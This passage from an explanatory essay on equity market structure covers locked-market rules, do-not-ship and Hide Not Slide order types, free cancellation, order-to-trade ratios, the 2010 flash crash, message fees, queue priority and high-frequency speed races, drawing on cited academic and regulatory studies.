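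Do-not-ship limit orders earned an average of 1.57 basis points after rebates, but would have lost 0.89 basis points if their owners had paid the routing fee. On a $20 share, that is a gain of about 0.3 cents compared with a loss of about 0.2 cents.

Fees explain only part of the finding that 57% of NYSE volume refused routing. In the study, do-not-ship orders made up about 26% of volume outside the opening and closing auctions, and orders that trade immediately or not at all made up the other 31%. This second type never waits in the book, so it cannot lock a market. Traders who use it refuse routing mainly for speed, because an exchange with out-of-date prices from its rivals may route an order to a quote that has already gone. The largest group within the 31% was intermarket sweep orders, which an exchange executes without checking prices elsewhere because the sender has already sent orders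 to take any better ones.

The main evidence that fees drive the use of do-not-ship orders is that traders used them more after the NYSE raised its rebates in May 2010 and January 2011. The increases came in stocks with narrow and medium spreads. In the third of stocks with the widest spreads, the changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

Li and colleagues compared only the month before each increase with the month after. May 2010 was also unusual because it included the flash crash of 6 May, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. However, the January increase produced nearly the same difference between narrow-spread and wide-spread stocks, and the NYSE's main competitors did not change their fees around either date.

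### Why the rules rewarded hiding and cancelling

An order can lock another exchange's quote only if it improves on the best price at its own exchange. A bid that joins the existing queue at $5.00 is safe because the exchange already displays that price, so only traders who try to narrow the spread risk locking a quote elsewhere.

That trader usually can't gain from being routed, either. Suppose the NYSE's best bid is $5.00 and a market maker raises it to $5.01. Nasdaq cannot be displaying an offer at $5.00, since that would have locked the NYSE's existing bid. If the order were routed to Nasdaq, the market maker would therefore pay the $5.01 they had already bid, plus the routing fee. Of the do-not-ship limit orders that improved the NYSE's best price, 82% did so by exactly one cent.

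About 12% of do-not-ship limit orders improved the best price on the NYSE, compared with under 3% of limit orders without special instructions. Regulation NMS was meant to encourage price-improving orders like these, but the lock ban often kept them from being displayed, and the fees made it cheaper to cancel them than to let them trade.

Hiding the order also keeps it from locking a displayed market. Of the fully hidden orders that the NYSE routed, 99.95% got a better price, while 81.5% of the partly displayed orders it routed on arrival got no price improvement and paid the fee.

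Even an order that had been waiting for several minutes could be routed away. On 1 July 2010 a seller had 10,000 shares of Callaway Golf on the NYSE at $6.04, displaying 100 at a time. After one batch sold, the NYSE needed a few milliseconds to display the next. Within three milliseconds, bids at $6.04 appeared on Nasdaq and the Boston Stock Exchange. The exchange that displays its quote second is the one that locks the market, so the NYSE sent the seller's shares to those exchanges instead of displaying them. Such cases made up only 0.052% of volume, but they show why a slow exchange is expensive for its customers.

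Exchanges kept refining these instructions. About 11% of do-not-ship volume still came from orders that took shares on the NYSE itself and incurred its taker fee, so in 2014 the NYSE introduced an "add-liquidity-only" order that could not take shares at all. It later revised the order to allow taking when this improved the price by at least a cent. That revision fits the fee explanation well, because traders were evidently willing to take shares when the better price outweighed the fee. In 2016 the NYSE added an order whose price adjusts by a cent when it would otherwise lock the market, and the new types replaced do-not-ship limit orders. By June 2021, orders that could not be routed to other exchanges accounted for 79% of NYSE volume.

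### Hide Not Slide

An order can lose its place in the queue when it is repriced, and one trading firm asked for a way around this. Direct Edge ran two trading platforms, EDGA and EDGX, which became exchanges in July 2010. When an order would have locked the market, the platforms originally "slid" it one cent away. In 2009, Direct Edge introduced an alternative called Hide Not Slide.

Suppose the national best bid is $10.00 and the best offer, on another exchange, is $10.01. G sends EDGA a bid of $10.01 with ordinary price sliding. H then sends the same bid with Hide Not Slide. EDGA cannot display either at $10.01, but it treats them differently:

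| | G: ordinary price sliding | H: Hide Not Slide |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | First | Second |
| Displayed price | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Price at which the order ranks and can trade | $10.00 | $10.01, hidden |
| When the other exchange's offer rises to $10.02 | Moves to $10.01 with a new time stamp | Appears at $10.01 with its original time stamp |
| Place in the queue at $10.01 | Behind H | Ahead of G |

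If a seller comes to EDGA while the market is still $10.00 to $10.01, H trades first because its hidden bid is higher. If the offer elsewhere moves up, H is ahead of G in the new queue, even though G arrived earlier and was willing to pay the same price. The two orders look identical on screen until then.

EDGX's version ranked H's order at the midpoint, $10.005, but let it trade at up to $10.01. The order received a new time stamp when it became visible, yet EDGX still placed it ahead of nearly every other order at that price.

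The SEC's *In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc* (2015), a settlement order, describes how this order type came about. In late 2008 a high-frequency trading firm, which the SEC calls Trading Firm A, complained to Direct Edge that sliding made it lose its place in the queue. The firm's strategy was to earn spreads, rebates or both, but it paid a taker fee on some of its repriced orders instead. It said that a better order type would probably raise the number of orders it sent from 4–5 million a day to 12–15 million. Direct Edge wanted the extra volume and agreed.

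Here the customer told the exchange why it wanted the instruction, which data on order flow can only suggest. The strategy needed the lock ban, because without it EDGA would have displayed both bids at $10.01 and G would have been first. But no court tested these findings, because the exchanges settled without admitting or denying them.

Trading Firm A and a second high-frequency firm also influenced the design of EDGX before it opened as an exchange. Direct Edge had planned to rank a new type of midpoint order ahead of Hide Not Slide, but reversed that decision after both firms objected. At the second firm's suggestion, Direct Edge also let some orders marked "post only" take shares when the better price was worth more than the lost rebate.

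The official rules of EDGA and EDGX described a single price-sliding process. In practice the exchanges ran three, none of which matched the description, and the rules never mentioned Hide Not Slide by name. Direct Edge had announced the order type by email to all subscribers in May 2009 and published technical specifications, but those documents were incomplete or soon out of date. It accurately explained the later changes only to some members, including the two high-frequency firms.

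ThinkAdvisor's *'Hide Not Slide' Orders Were Slippery and Hidden* (2015) suggested that traders used the inferior version mainly because it was the default. It was the default on EDGX from October 2010, but on EDGA, Hide Not Slide was the default for all but about a month of the period after EDGA became an exchange. Before the switch on EDGX, Direct Edge reminded the high-frequency firms to mark their orders explicitly, after its staff noted that it could otherwise lose substantial revenue.

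In January 2015 the two exchanges agreed to pay $14 million, which the SEC (2015) described as its largest penalty against a national securities exchange. They had failed to file accurate rules and to follow the rules on file. The SEC did not charge the trading firms, and it had approved rules describing Hide Not Slide a few months before the settlement. In July 2015 EDGX proposed replacing the order type (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2015).

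### Who benefits from a long menu

Hide Not Slide could help the traders on the other side. In the example, a seller on EDGA could get $10.01 from H's hidden bid when the best displayed bid anywhere was $10.00. The main objection to the order type is that G didn't know what H knew, and clear rules would have fixed that.

Other traders had good reason to accept routing. An investor who expects the price to rise wants the shares now, while a market maker who misses one trade can wait for the next. Li and colleagues estimated what the owners of routed limit orders would have lost by refusing routing and trying again later. By the end of the day, prices had moved against them by an average of 4.13 basis points, about twice the average fee of 2.11. For do-not-ship orders that the NYSE cancelled, the equivalent cost was 0.95 basis points, too small to distinguish from zero.

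These averages don't show that each customer made a deliberate choice. The NYSE records do not identify traders, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have been naive customers whose brokers served them badly by accepting the routing. The estimate for cancelled orders relies on hypothetical prices because the records do not include live quotes from other exchanges.

Some order types have little to do with fees. In an earlier draft of *Who Uses Which Order Type and Why?*, Li, Ye and Zheng describe one for companies buying back their own shares, which keeps the purchase price within limits that the SEC set to discourage companies from pushing up their share price. Nearly all of these orders accepted routing. Every order type in the draft that earned a positive return beyond the first day also accepted routing, so the instructions that helped market makers were not generally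 the best choice for long-term investors.

Li and colleagues describe the special instructions as a market solution to a problem that the rules created. That seems right for the firms that use them, since a market maker who had to pay the routing fee would post fewer aggressive quotes. The drawback is complexity, which a firm with its own programmers can handle more easily than an ordinary investor.

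### If the SEC repeals the rules

In June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing the ban on locked markets along with Rule 611. The ban is now Rule 610(e), but it appears as Rule 610(d) in older documents, including the Direct Edge order and Li and colleagues' paper. According to Skadden's *A New Era for Equity Market Structure* (2026), the SEC expects that allowing locked markets could reduce complexity by eliminating specialised order types.

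The comment period closed in August, and both provisions remain in force. Gayed reports that in October the SEC's director of trading and markets said his staff were working through more than 1,200 comment letters. Schmerken (2026), in *SEC’s Bid to End Order Protection Rule Stirs Industry Debate*, found that many of the letter writers agreed that Rule 611 had fragmented trading. Opponents of the repeal include Citadel Securities, a large market maker, which argued that investors could end up paying for it.

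On Li and colleagues' account, repeal should shorten the list of order types and also make locked markets common in stocks with narrow spreads. In one of their examples, a market maker breaks even by buying at $4.999 or selling at $5.001, and the rebate is 0.20 cents. Bidding $5.00 is profitable because the rebate lowers the net price to $4.998. But if Nasdaq displays an offer at $5.00, the NYSE cannot display a bid above $4.99. After repeal it could display the $5.00 bid, and a seller on the NYSE would receive a cent more before fees. The NYSE no longer has the old do-not-ship orders, so whether refusals decline will have to be tested on their successors, the orders that slide or hide to avoid a lock.

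Add-liquidity-only orders should remain popular, because market makers will still want to avoid taker fees on the exchange where they post. Instructions that hide an order's size should also remain in use, because investors with large orders will still want them. Intermarket sweep orders, which made up about 18% of NYSE volume outside the auctions in the 2010–11 sample, would lose their purpose, since there would be no Rule 611 to comply with.

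Some routing would probably continue too. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, points out that the national best bid and offer would remain as a benchmark, and Skadden notes that brokers would still owe their customers best execution. Li and colleagues warn that an exchange allowed to display locked quotes might keep orders whose owners would rather trade immediately elsewhere. They suggest allowing a lock only when the trader asks for it, which would protect investors who want their orders routed but would add another order type.

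The proposal does not apply to listed options, which have their own rules against locked markets, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026). Options could therefore serve as a rough comparison group. If the use of sliding orders falls in shares but not in options, a general change in trading technology is less likely to be the cause.

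## Free cancellation and quotes that vanish

Most exchanges charge for trades but not for cancellations. When messages are free, the last term in the maker's profit line is zero, so a maker can send thousands of messages per trade without earning any less.

Free cancellation makes it profitable to withdraw quotes on weak evidence. Trader B in the first order book was caught with a stale quote when bad news arrived. If B can cancel for free, it loses only its place in the queue by reacting to a false alarm, so it should cancel at the first sign of news, even if most such signs are false.

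Free cancellation also encourages makers to offer the same shares on several exchanges. A maker that wants to sell 100 shares doesn't know which exchange the next buyer will choose, so it can offer 100 on each of four exchanges and cancel the other three offers once one trades. The exchanges together display 400 shares, though the maker wants to sell only 100. If a second buyer arrives before the cancellations do, the maker may sell more than it intended.

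A third use is probing for hidden orders. Suppose the best bid is $10.00, the best offer is $10.03, and a seller suspects there is a hidden bid in between. The seller offers shares at $10.02. If there is a hidden bid at that price, the order trades immediately. If not, the seller cancels and tries $10.01.

### Fleeting orders

Hasbrouck and Saar (2009), in *Technology and liquidity provision*, studied "fleeting orders", which they defined as limit orders cancelled within two seconds. In their sample of 100 Nasdaq stocks on INET, an electronic order book, over a third of the limit orders that did not trade on arrival were fleeting. Traders appeared to be chasing a moving price or searching for hidden orders. Hasbrouck and Saar attributed the growth of fleeting orders to better technology, a more active trading culture, the spread of trading across venues and the greater use of hidden orders.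 None of these is a change in cancellation fees, so free cancellation looks more like a condition for fleeting orders than the cause of their growth.

Two seconds is long enough for a person to change their mind. *Ultra-Fast Activity and Intraday Market Quality* (Cartea, Payne and colleagues, 2018) uses a stricter limit of 100 milliseconds, the same threshold as for a false start in athletics. Only a machine can post and cancel an order that quickly. In the paper's Nasdaq data for March 2013, orders cancelled this quickly made up less than a fifth of all cancellations.

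A high cancellation rate can come from different kinds of behaviour. A market maker who updates a price cancels one order and enters another, but wants to trade throughout. A market maker with duplicate quotes on four exchanges would accept a trade on any one of them, but not on all four. Other traders post orders they never want filled, to mislead others about supply and demand or to slow rivals down with a flood of messages.

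Records of messages often don't show which of these happened. *Low-latency trading* (Hasbrouck and Saar, 2013) gives two examples from the shares of ADC Telecommunications on the morning of 2 October 2007. In the first, one algorithm trying to buy 100 shares and another trying to buy 300 kept outbidding each other, so the best bid flickered between $20.04 and $20.05 for over a minute, until somebody sold to the 300-share buyer. A few minutes later, what looked like a single algorithm entered and cancelled offers to sell 100 shares, sending 142 messages in 78 seconds while almost nothing else happened in the stock. The first case looks like ordinary competition for the front of the queue. Hasbrouck and Saar could only guess at the purpose of the second, which might have been to provoke other algorithms into reacting.

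One study showed that many short-lived orders belong to longer attempts to trade. It treated a cancellation and a new order as steps in one strategy if the new order had the same size and direction and followed within 100 milliseconds. This linked about 60% of the cancellations in its October 2007 sample. At least part of the order eventually traded in 38% of the resulting chains, and in 43% of chains with 100 or more messages. Some of the links are probably wrong, because the data don't identify traders. The method also leaves about 40% of cancellations unexplained, and these could include duplicate quotes and orders never meant to trade.

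### How many messages an honest maker sends

The order-to-trade ratio is the number of messages that enter, change or cancel orders, divided by the number of trades. In *Algos gone wild*, Khomyn and Putniņš (2021) modelled how high this ratio would be if the only trader posting orders were a market maker who wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

The maker chooses which signals to watch, such as the price of a related share or of the same share on another exchange. Suppose a signal changes *s* times a minute, and a fraction *q* of the changes are useful, meaning they would lead the maker to revise its quotes. Processing each change costs *c*, useful or not. Traders arrive *m* times a minute and trade against the maker's quotes. If the maker has missed a useful change before a trade, it loses *k* on a stale quote.

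Changes and trades arrive at random, so the chance that a useful change comes before the next trade is *sq* ÷ (*m* + *sq*). The maker watches the signal if the losses it avoids exceed the cost of monitoring:

**m × sq ÷ (m + sq) × k > s × c**

Suppose a stock trades 10 times a minute, and a market maker can watch a signal that changes 200 times a minute, with half the changes useful. Suppose also, with invented dollar amounts, that a stale trade costs the maker $3 (a three-cent move on 100 shares) and each change costs 5 cents to process. Watching the signal saves 10 × 100/110 × $3, or about $27 a minute, and costs 200 × $0.05, or $10 a minute, so the maker watches it.

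Each useful change leads the maker to update both its bid and its offer, which takes two messages. Each trade also leads it to update both. The ratio is therefore:

**order-to-trade ratio = 2 + 2 × (useful signal arrivals ÷ trades)**

With 100 useful arrivals and 10 trades a minute, the maker sends 220 messages and the ratio is 22. If trading slows to 5 trades a minute, the maker sends 210 messages and the ratio is 42. The maker is following the same strategy and sending slightly fewer messages, but its ratio has almost doubled.

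The SEC reported in 2013 that traders cancelled 96.8% of orders before execution, according to Khomyn and Putniņš. If every message in the same example replaces an old quote with a new one, then with 10 trades a minute, 210 of the 220 quotes never trade, which is 95%. With 5 trades a minute, the figure is 98%. So we would expect a cancellation rate of about 97% from a maker that is just keeping its prices up to date.

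Duplicate quotes raise the ratio further. A maker who posts the same quotes on four exchanges has to update all four, so a ratio of 22 becomes 88. The ratio rises most on small exchanges. In the ten-trade example, the maker sends 220 messages a minute to each exchange. An exchange with 70% of the trades has a ratio of about 31, and one with 10% has a ratio of 220.

### Which ratios look suspicious

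Khomyn and Putniņš compared these predictions with US data from 1998 to 2018. They counted changes in the price or size of the best quotes, so their figures leave out messages deeper in the order book. The average stock had a ratio of 17, while the average exchange-traded fund, whose shares trade like a company's, had a ratio of 349. Most of these funds track an index, so a market maker can watch index futures and the fund's underlying shares, and nearly every change in them is useful.

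The average ratio was 41 on the NYSE, which had 41% of trading in the sample, and 158 on Nasdaq's Philadelphia exchange, which had less than 1%. Ratios were also 32% higher on inverted exchanges after allowing for other differences. Inverted fees create net prices between the ticks, which gives makers more reason to revise a quote after a small change in value.

Most of these results are correlations, and Khomyn and Putniņš don't claim they are more than that. The exception comes from January 2002, when the NYSE changed its disclosure rule to let traders see the orders in its book and Nasdaq changed nothing. Order-to-trade ratios then rose more in stocks with a larger share of their trading on the NYSE. A general trend in technology would have affected the other stocks too, so this is good evidence that giving market makers more to watch leads them to send more messages.

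Khomyn and Putniņš calculated the ratio expected from honest market making for 715 stock-days (one stock on one day) in November 2018. Actual ratios were lower than expected on average, but 17% were higher. They consider those stock-days worth investigating, but not proof of wrongdoing.

The 17% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. The calculation assumes the maker watches only one signal, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, which makes the expected ratio too low. It also assumes the maker quotes on every exchange that trades the stock, which makes the expected ratio too high, because the study's own data suggest that makers skip some exchanges once there are more than about four. The adjustments for different kinds of stock are based on traders' actual ratios, so abuse that was common in one kind of stock would look normal there. A few seconds of misconduct can also easily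 go unnoticed in a daily ratio.

### Fast cancelling on ordinary days

Even honest updating could leave investors worse off if quotes disappear before they can trade. In *Low-latency trading*, Hasbrouck and Saar tested this by counting the long chains of linked orders active in each ten-minute period. They studied 351 large Nasdaq stocks in October 2007, when the market was calm, and 399 in June 2008, when share prices were falling.

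When more chains than usual were active in a stock, its spread was narrower, more shares were waiting near the best price, and its price fluctuated less. The correlation between active chains and the spread was −0.32 in the calm month and −0.37 in the bad one. Narrow spreads might attract algorithms rather than result from them, so Hasbrouck and Saar used further estimates to separate cause from effect. They concluded that fast trading had improved these measures of market quality.

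Cartea and colleagues got the opposite result with a similar method. They studied 120 stocks minute by minute in March of every year from 2007 to 2015. In minutes when traders posted and cancelled more orders within 100 milliseconds, spreads were wider and fewer shares were on offer.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different behaviour. The earlier one tracks chains of orders placed in repeated attempts to trade. Cartea and colleagues measure orders posted and cancelled within a tenth of a second, which they find are associated with a thinner order book. When they rebuilt the earlier measure for March 2013, it had a very low correlation with their own and was still associated with better market conditions.

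Cause and effect are less certain in the second case. Cartea and colleagues think the rapid cancellations may do harm, and their result holds after they control for volatility and market-wide conditions. But when better-informed traders are active, market makers have reason both to cancel quickly and to widen their spreads. The 100-millisecond orders could therefore be a result of adverse selection, which is hard to rule out because the data don't identify traders.

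### The Flash Crash

Hasbrouck and Saar caution that their findings do not imply that fast traders would calm the market during very brief episodes such as the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That crash began in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract that trades on a single exchange in Chicago, where no firm is obliged to keep posting quotes. The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, reconstructed what happened there in their official report.

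Waiting buy orders had already fallen from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon, according to figures from the regulators' report cited in FOW's trade-press article *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

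HFTs and other traders bought the contracts at first, but the HFTs soon began to trade largely with one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, while buying only about 200 more than they sold. This trading sped up the selling program, which set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume, so every extra 1,000 contracts traded allowed it to sell about 90 more in the next minute.

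By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover. The disruption lasted longer elsewhere. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

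*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, including the accounts on each side. It classifies as HFTs the 16 busiest accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. The HFTs' trading changed little as the price fell, which suggests they did not panic. The relation between price changes and their purchases and sales was about the same as on the previous days, and their share of volume fell only from 34% to 29%.

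The HFTs together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. In the minutes before the bottom, long-term sellers were trying to sell roughly 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers wanted. The HFTs would not have absorbed that excess whether or not they kept trading. Shortly before the pause, as the price fell sharply further, they also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. The slower market makers, about 190 smaller accounts, did change how they traded.

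Some of the vanished depth may have been traded rather than cancelled. On the three earlier days, HFTs accounted for 34% of the buying that took waiting offers, but for 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before the best offer rose. Kirilenko and colleagues link this tendency to buy the last contracts at a price to picking off stale quotes, and found much the same pattern on the day of the crash.

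The trade records don't include cancellations, so they cannot show who withdrew their quotes. According to FOW, the official report found that some firms widened their quotes and others stopped quoting. Free cancellation made that easy, but cancellation was equally free on the days before the crash, so the crash is not evidence of whether the rule made the market fragile.

A small charge per message would probably also have failed to keep those firms in the market, because leaving takes one message per order, whereas quoting all day takes thousands. A duty to keep quoting would address withdrawal more directly, but firms would want to be paid for accepting it, since they would have to buy from someone selling many times more than they normally hold.

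### Putting a price on messages

The better argument for charging is that messages impose costs on exchanges, brokers and regulators, which all have to process them. In 2013 the NYSE was receiving four to five terabytes of data a day. Jones accepts that fees are appropriate if excessive messages burden others, but warns that a message tax could raise volatility and make shares harder to trade. He also expects that forcing orders to stay in the book for a minimum time would severely discourage makers. Under such a rule, B would have had to leave its $10.00 bid in place after reading the bad news.

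The maker from the earlier example shows where a message fee would do the most harm. Suppose it quotes on four exchanges, and each starts charging one cent a message. Every useful change in the signal requires eight messages, so 100 useful changes a minute would cost it $8. The amounts in the table are in dollars a minute.

| Trades a minute | Losses avoided | Monitoring cost | Message fees | Gain from watching the signal |
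|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.27 | 10.00 | 8.00 | **9.27** |
| 5 | 14.29 | 10.00 | 8.00 | **−3.71** |

The maker carries on in the busier stock. In the quieter one, it can either ignore the signal, in which case it will widen its spread to cover the extra losses on stale quotes, or keep watching the signal but quote on only one exchange, where the fees come to $2 and it still makes a small gain. If it ignores the signal, the order-to-trade ratio across the four exchanges drops from 168 to 8. A regulator might count that as a success, although investors would get worse prices.

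Australia, Germany, Italy and the Oslo exchange have all introduced charges on messages. The Italian and Norwegian fees both targeted traders with high order-to-trade ratios. In Italy, Friedrich and Payne found in 2015 that the order book became thinner and recovered less well, while spreads hardly changed. Someone buying a few shares would barely have noticed, but a large order would have moved the price more. In Oslo, however, Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard found in 2018 that the fee made no substantial difference to market quality.

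Khomyn and Putniņš, who review both studies, suggest that Oslo avoided the harm because its fee came with incentives for traders to keep supplying quotes. This makes sense, since a reward for posting quotes can offset a market maker's higher cost per message. But a comparison of two exchanges can't establish that the incentives made the difference. A fee that starts at a high enough ratio would also do little harm, because ordinary market makers would never pay it.

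A single threshold for the whole market would catch the wrong traders. If it were set at a ratio of 100 on Khomyn and Putniņš's measure, the average exchange-traded fund and the average security on Nasdaq's Philadelphia exchange would exceed it, while the average stock's ratio could rise fivefold before anyone paid the fee. Khomyn and Putniņš propose comparing each ratio with the level expected for that security, day and exchange. The adjustment for the day matters because ratios rise with volatility. Under a fixed threshold, market makers would be most likely to owe the fee on turbulent days, when a stale quote costs them most and the order book may already be thin.

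## Time priority, speed races and quote stuffing

Free cancellation protects a maker only if the cancellation reaches the exchange before somebody trades against the stale quote. The exchange's computer handles messages about each share one at a time, in order of arrival, so arriving a millionth of a second earlier is as good as arriving an hour earlier. Price-time priority dates from human trading, when nobody could have measured such a small lead, but computers apply the rule literally, which makes it valuable to be very slightly faster than everyone else.

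### What a place in the queue is worth

Suppose the makers in a share need a spread of 1.5 cents to break even, but the one-cent tick forces them to quote two. Nobody can compete away the half-cent surplus by quoting a slightly better price, so it goes to whoever quoted first under time priority. Yao and Ye (2018), in *Why Trading Speed Matters*, describe this as "queue rationing under price controls". The tick sets a minimum price for the makers' service, and more makers want to supply it at that price than takers need, so the makers queue.

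According to *Queuing Uncertainty of Limit Orders*, the same order can be profitable at the front of the queue and lose money at the back, because only large orders reach the back, and large orders often come from people with bad news. Suppose two market makers each bid for 100 shares when the spread is two cents, so each earns one cent a share before adverse selection. Half the sellers who arrive want to sell 100 shares, and the midpoint then stays where it is. The other half want to sell 200 shares, and the midpoint then falls by 1.5 cents. The maker at the front trades with every seller and earns an average of 0.25 cents a share, while the maker at the back trades only with the large sellers and loses 0.5 cents a share.

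The maker in front trades with every seller, loses an average of 0.75 cents a share to adverse selection and keeps 0.25 cents. The maker behind trades only with the large sellers and loses a net half a cent a share. The maker in front would break even at a spread of 1.5 cents, but the maker behind would need a spread of 3 cents. Whenever the price moves to a new level, a new queue forms there, and the maker with the fastest message gets the front place.

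The one-cent tick often stops the spread from narrowing further. Yao and Ye (2013), in *Tick Size Constraints, Market Structure, and Liquidity*, cite a Credit Suisse study which found that half of the S&P stocks priced below $100 had a quoted spread of exactly one cent. One cent is also a larger fraction of the price of a cheap share. In January 2010, it was about 30 basis points of a Citigroup share at around $3.30, but only 1.7 basis points of an HSBC share at around $59 (Ye, University of Illinois, draft sent to the SEC, 2014).

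If queue rents attract fast traders, HFTs should do more of the market making in low-priced shares. Yao and Ye checked this with Nasdaq data from October 2010 that distinguish HFTs from other traders in 117 stocks. Among large companies, HFTs had posted the waiting order for 49% of trading volume in low-priced shares and 36% in high-priced shares.

Slower traders were 2.7 times as likely as HFTs to be alone at the best price, so fast firms don't seem to win this business by offering better prices, even though they lose less to adverse selection. In the large, low-priced stocks, both groups quoted the same best price 95.4% of the time, and the order of arrival mostly determined who traded.

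Companies with cheap shares differ from other companies in many ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the tick causes the difference. The University of Illinois draft has a better test, which compares pairs of exchange-traded funds that track the same index. When one fund splits its shares, each old share becomes several cheaper ones, so one cent is a larger fraction of the price, but the fund's assets and index stay the same. After splits, HFTs did more of the market making in the split fund than in the paired one, and spreads widened relative to the price. After reverse splits, which raise the price of each share, HFTs did less of the market making and trading became cheaper.

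This evidence is strong by the standards of the fee studies, because the behaviour rises and falls back with the relative tick, and the paired fund rules out news about the index as the cause. A lower share price may also attract small investors, whom market makers like to trade with, so the experiment isn't perfectly clean.

Traders who can't get to the front of the queue can sometimes pay to avoid it by posting on an inverted exchange. In October 2010, Direct Edge's two platforms were nearly identical except that EDGA had inverted pricing and EDGX had standard pricing. Yao and Ye found that EDGA handled 64% of the pair's combined volume in large companies with low share prices, and a smaller percentage as share prices rose. Slower traders posted there more often than HFTs did. Paying to avoid the queue therefore seems most popular where the tick is largest relative to the share price.

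### The race for a stale quote

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that continuous trading would produce speed races even if nobody had private information. In classic models of adverse selection, a maker loses to someone who knows more, but in their model everybody sees the same public signal, such as a jump in the price of index futures in Chicago, and knows which quotes it has made stale. The maker sends a cancellation while rivals send orders to trade at the old price, which traders call sniping, and the exchange has to process one of these messages first.

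The maker is at a disadvantage even when all the firms are equally fast, because it avoids a loss only if its cancellation arrives before every other firm's order. With five firms, including the maker, this happens one time in five.

We can work out what this does to the spread. Suppose there are *N* equally fast firms, one of which is the maker. Investors trade with the maker *i* times a minute and pay the half-spread *h* each time. Public news moves the value of the share by *J* cents, *j* times a minute, so each piece of news makes the stale quote worth *J* − *h* to whoever gets it. Then, per share:

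**maker's profit = *i* × *h* − *j* × (*J* − *h*) × (*N* − 1) ÷ *N***

**each sniper's profit = *j* × (*J* − *h*) ÷ *N***

Firms can choose either role, so the spread settles where the two profits are equal, which happens when:

***i* × *h* = *j* × (*J* − *h*)**

For example, suppose investors arrive 10 times a minute, news arrives once a minute and moves the value by 5.5 cents, and each trade is for 100 shares. The half-spread is then 0.5 cents. Investors pay the maker $5 a minute, and once a minute the news leaves a stale quote worth $5 to a sniper. With five firms, the maker loses an average of $4 a minute to snipers and keeps $1, while each of the four snipers makes $1.

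Neither the number of firms nor their speed appears in the last equation. If ten firms compete instead of five, the spread stays the same and each firm gets half as much. If every firm doubles its speed, the maker escapes sniping no more often than before. The example has no private information and no tick, so the whole spread covers losses from sniping, and investors pay for it.

Each firm still has a reason to buy speed. Aldridge presents the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by taking a certain action whatever the other does, but both end up worse off when both take it than if neither had. Suppose two firms compete for $4 a minute, a faster connection costs $1 a minute, and firms of equal speed split the money. The table gives the first firm's profit per minute.

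| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays slow** | $2 | $0 |
| **Firm buys speed** | $3 | $1 |

Buying speed earns a firm $1 more whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it and each earns $1 instead of the $2 it would earn if neither did. When a faster connection goes on sale, they face the same choice again. Firms have bought microwave links between financial centres, put their algorithms directly onto chips and rented space next to the exchange's computers. In April 2021, dedicated satellite links between continents were in the news.

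Some of this spending gets news into prices sooner, but it is hard to see who benefits when a price adjusts five millionths of a second earlier. Budish, Cramton and Shim regard the race as socially wasteful for that reason.

### What the races cost in London

For years, the trading industry and its critics argued about sniping without knowing how common it was. The usual order-book data contain trades and successful cancellations but not the attempts that came too late, so they leave out the losers of races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include those failed attempts and which the British regulator obtained using its legal powers. The records contain 2.2 billion messages, covering about 350 large companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

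The researchers looked for moments when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Either all of them were trying to take the quote, or some were trying to take it and others to cancel. For companies in the FTSE 100 index, they found:

- The average share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute.
- The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races the winner's message had actually reached the exchange slightly later, and won because of small random delays inside the exchange's own system.
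- About 22% of trading volume took place in races.
- The average race was worth a little over half a tick, or about £2. About a fifth of races had lost the winner money one second later.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the taking in races but had posted only 42% of the quotes taken, so on balance they were sniping other people's orders. Makers, even the fastest, lost money on average when a race hit their quotes, but made a modest profit on their other trades. This is consistent with Budish, Cramton and Shim's account of races.

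Race profits equalled 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races, or about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. The average effective spread was just over 3 basis points. Dividing the first figure by the second, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading would cost investors 17% less without these races. They estimate annual race profits at about £60 million in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion in stock markets worldwide.

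The counts of races are more reliable than the last few figures. The 17% is calculated by assuming that makers would pass on everything they no longer lost to snipers. The global figure assumes that other stock markets have the same relation between race profits, volume and volatility as London had in nine weeks of 2015. The estimates also depend heavily on what counts as simultaneous. When the time limit was varied from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds, the global estimate ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, and at 3 milliseconds races made up 44% of FTSE 100 volume.

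A large fund would notice half a basis point, though an ordinary saver hardly would. The amounts also help explain why firms spend so much on speed, since a handful of them share the winnings.

### Slowing everybody else down

Only the lead over a rival matters in a speed race, so a trader who delays a rival by ten microseconds gains as much as one who buys a connection ten microseconds faster, and sending messages is usually free. Quote stuffing means sending and cancelling very many orders to slow other traders down. Researchers often use the term for any sudden burst of orders and cancellations, whatever its purpose, so it's safer to call what they observe a burst.

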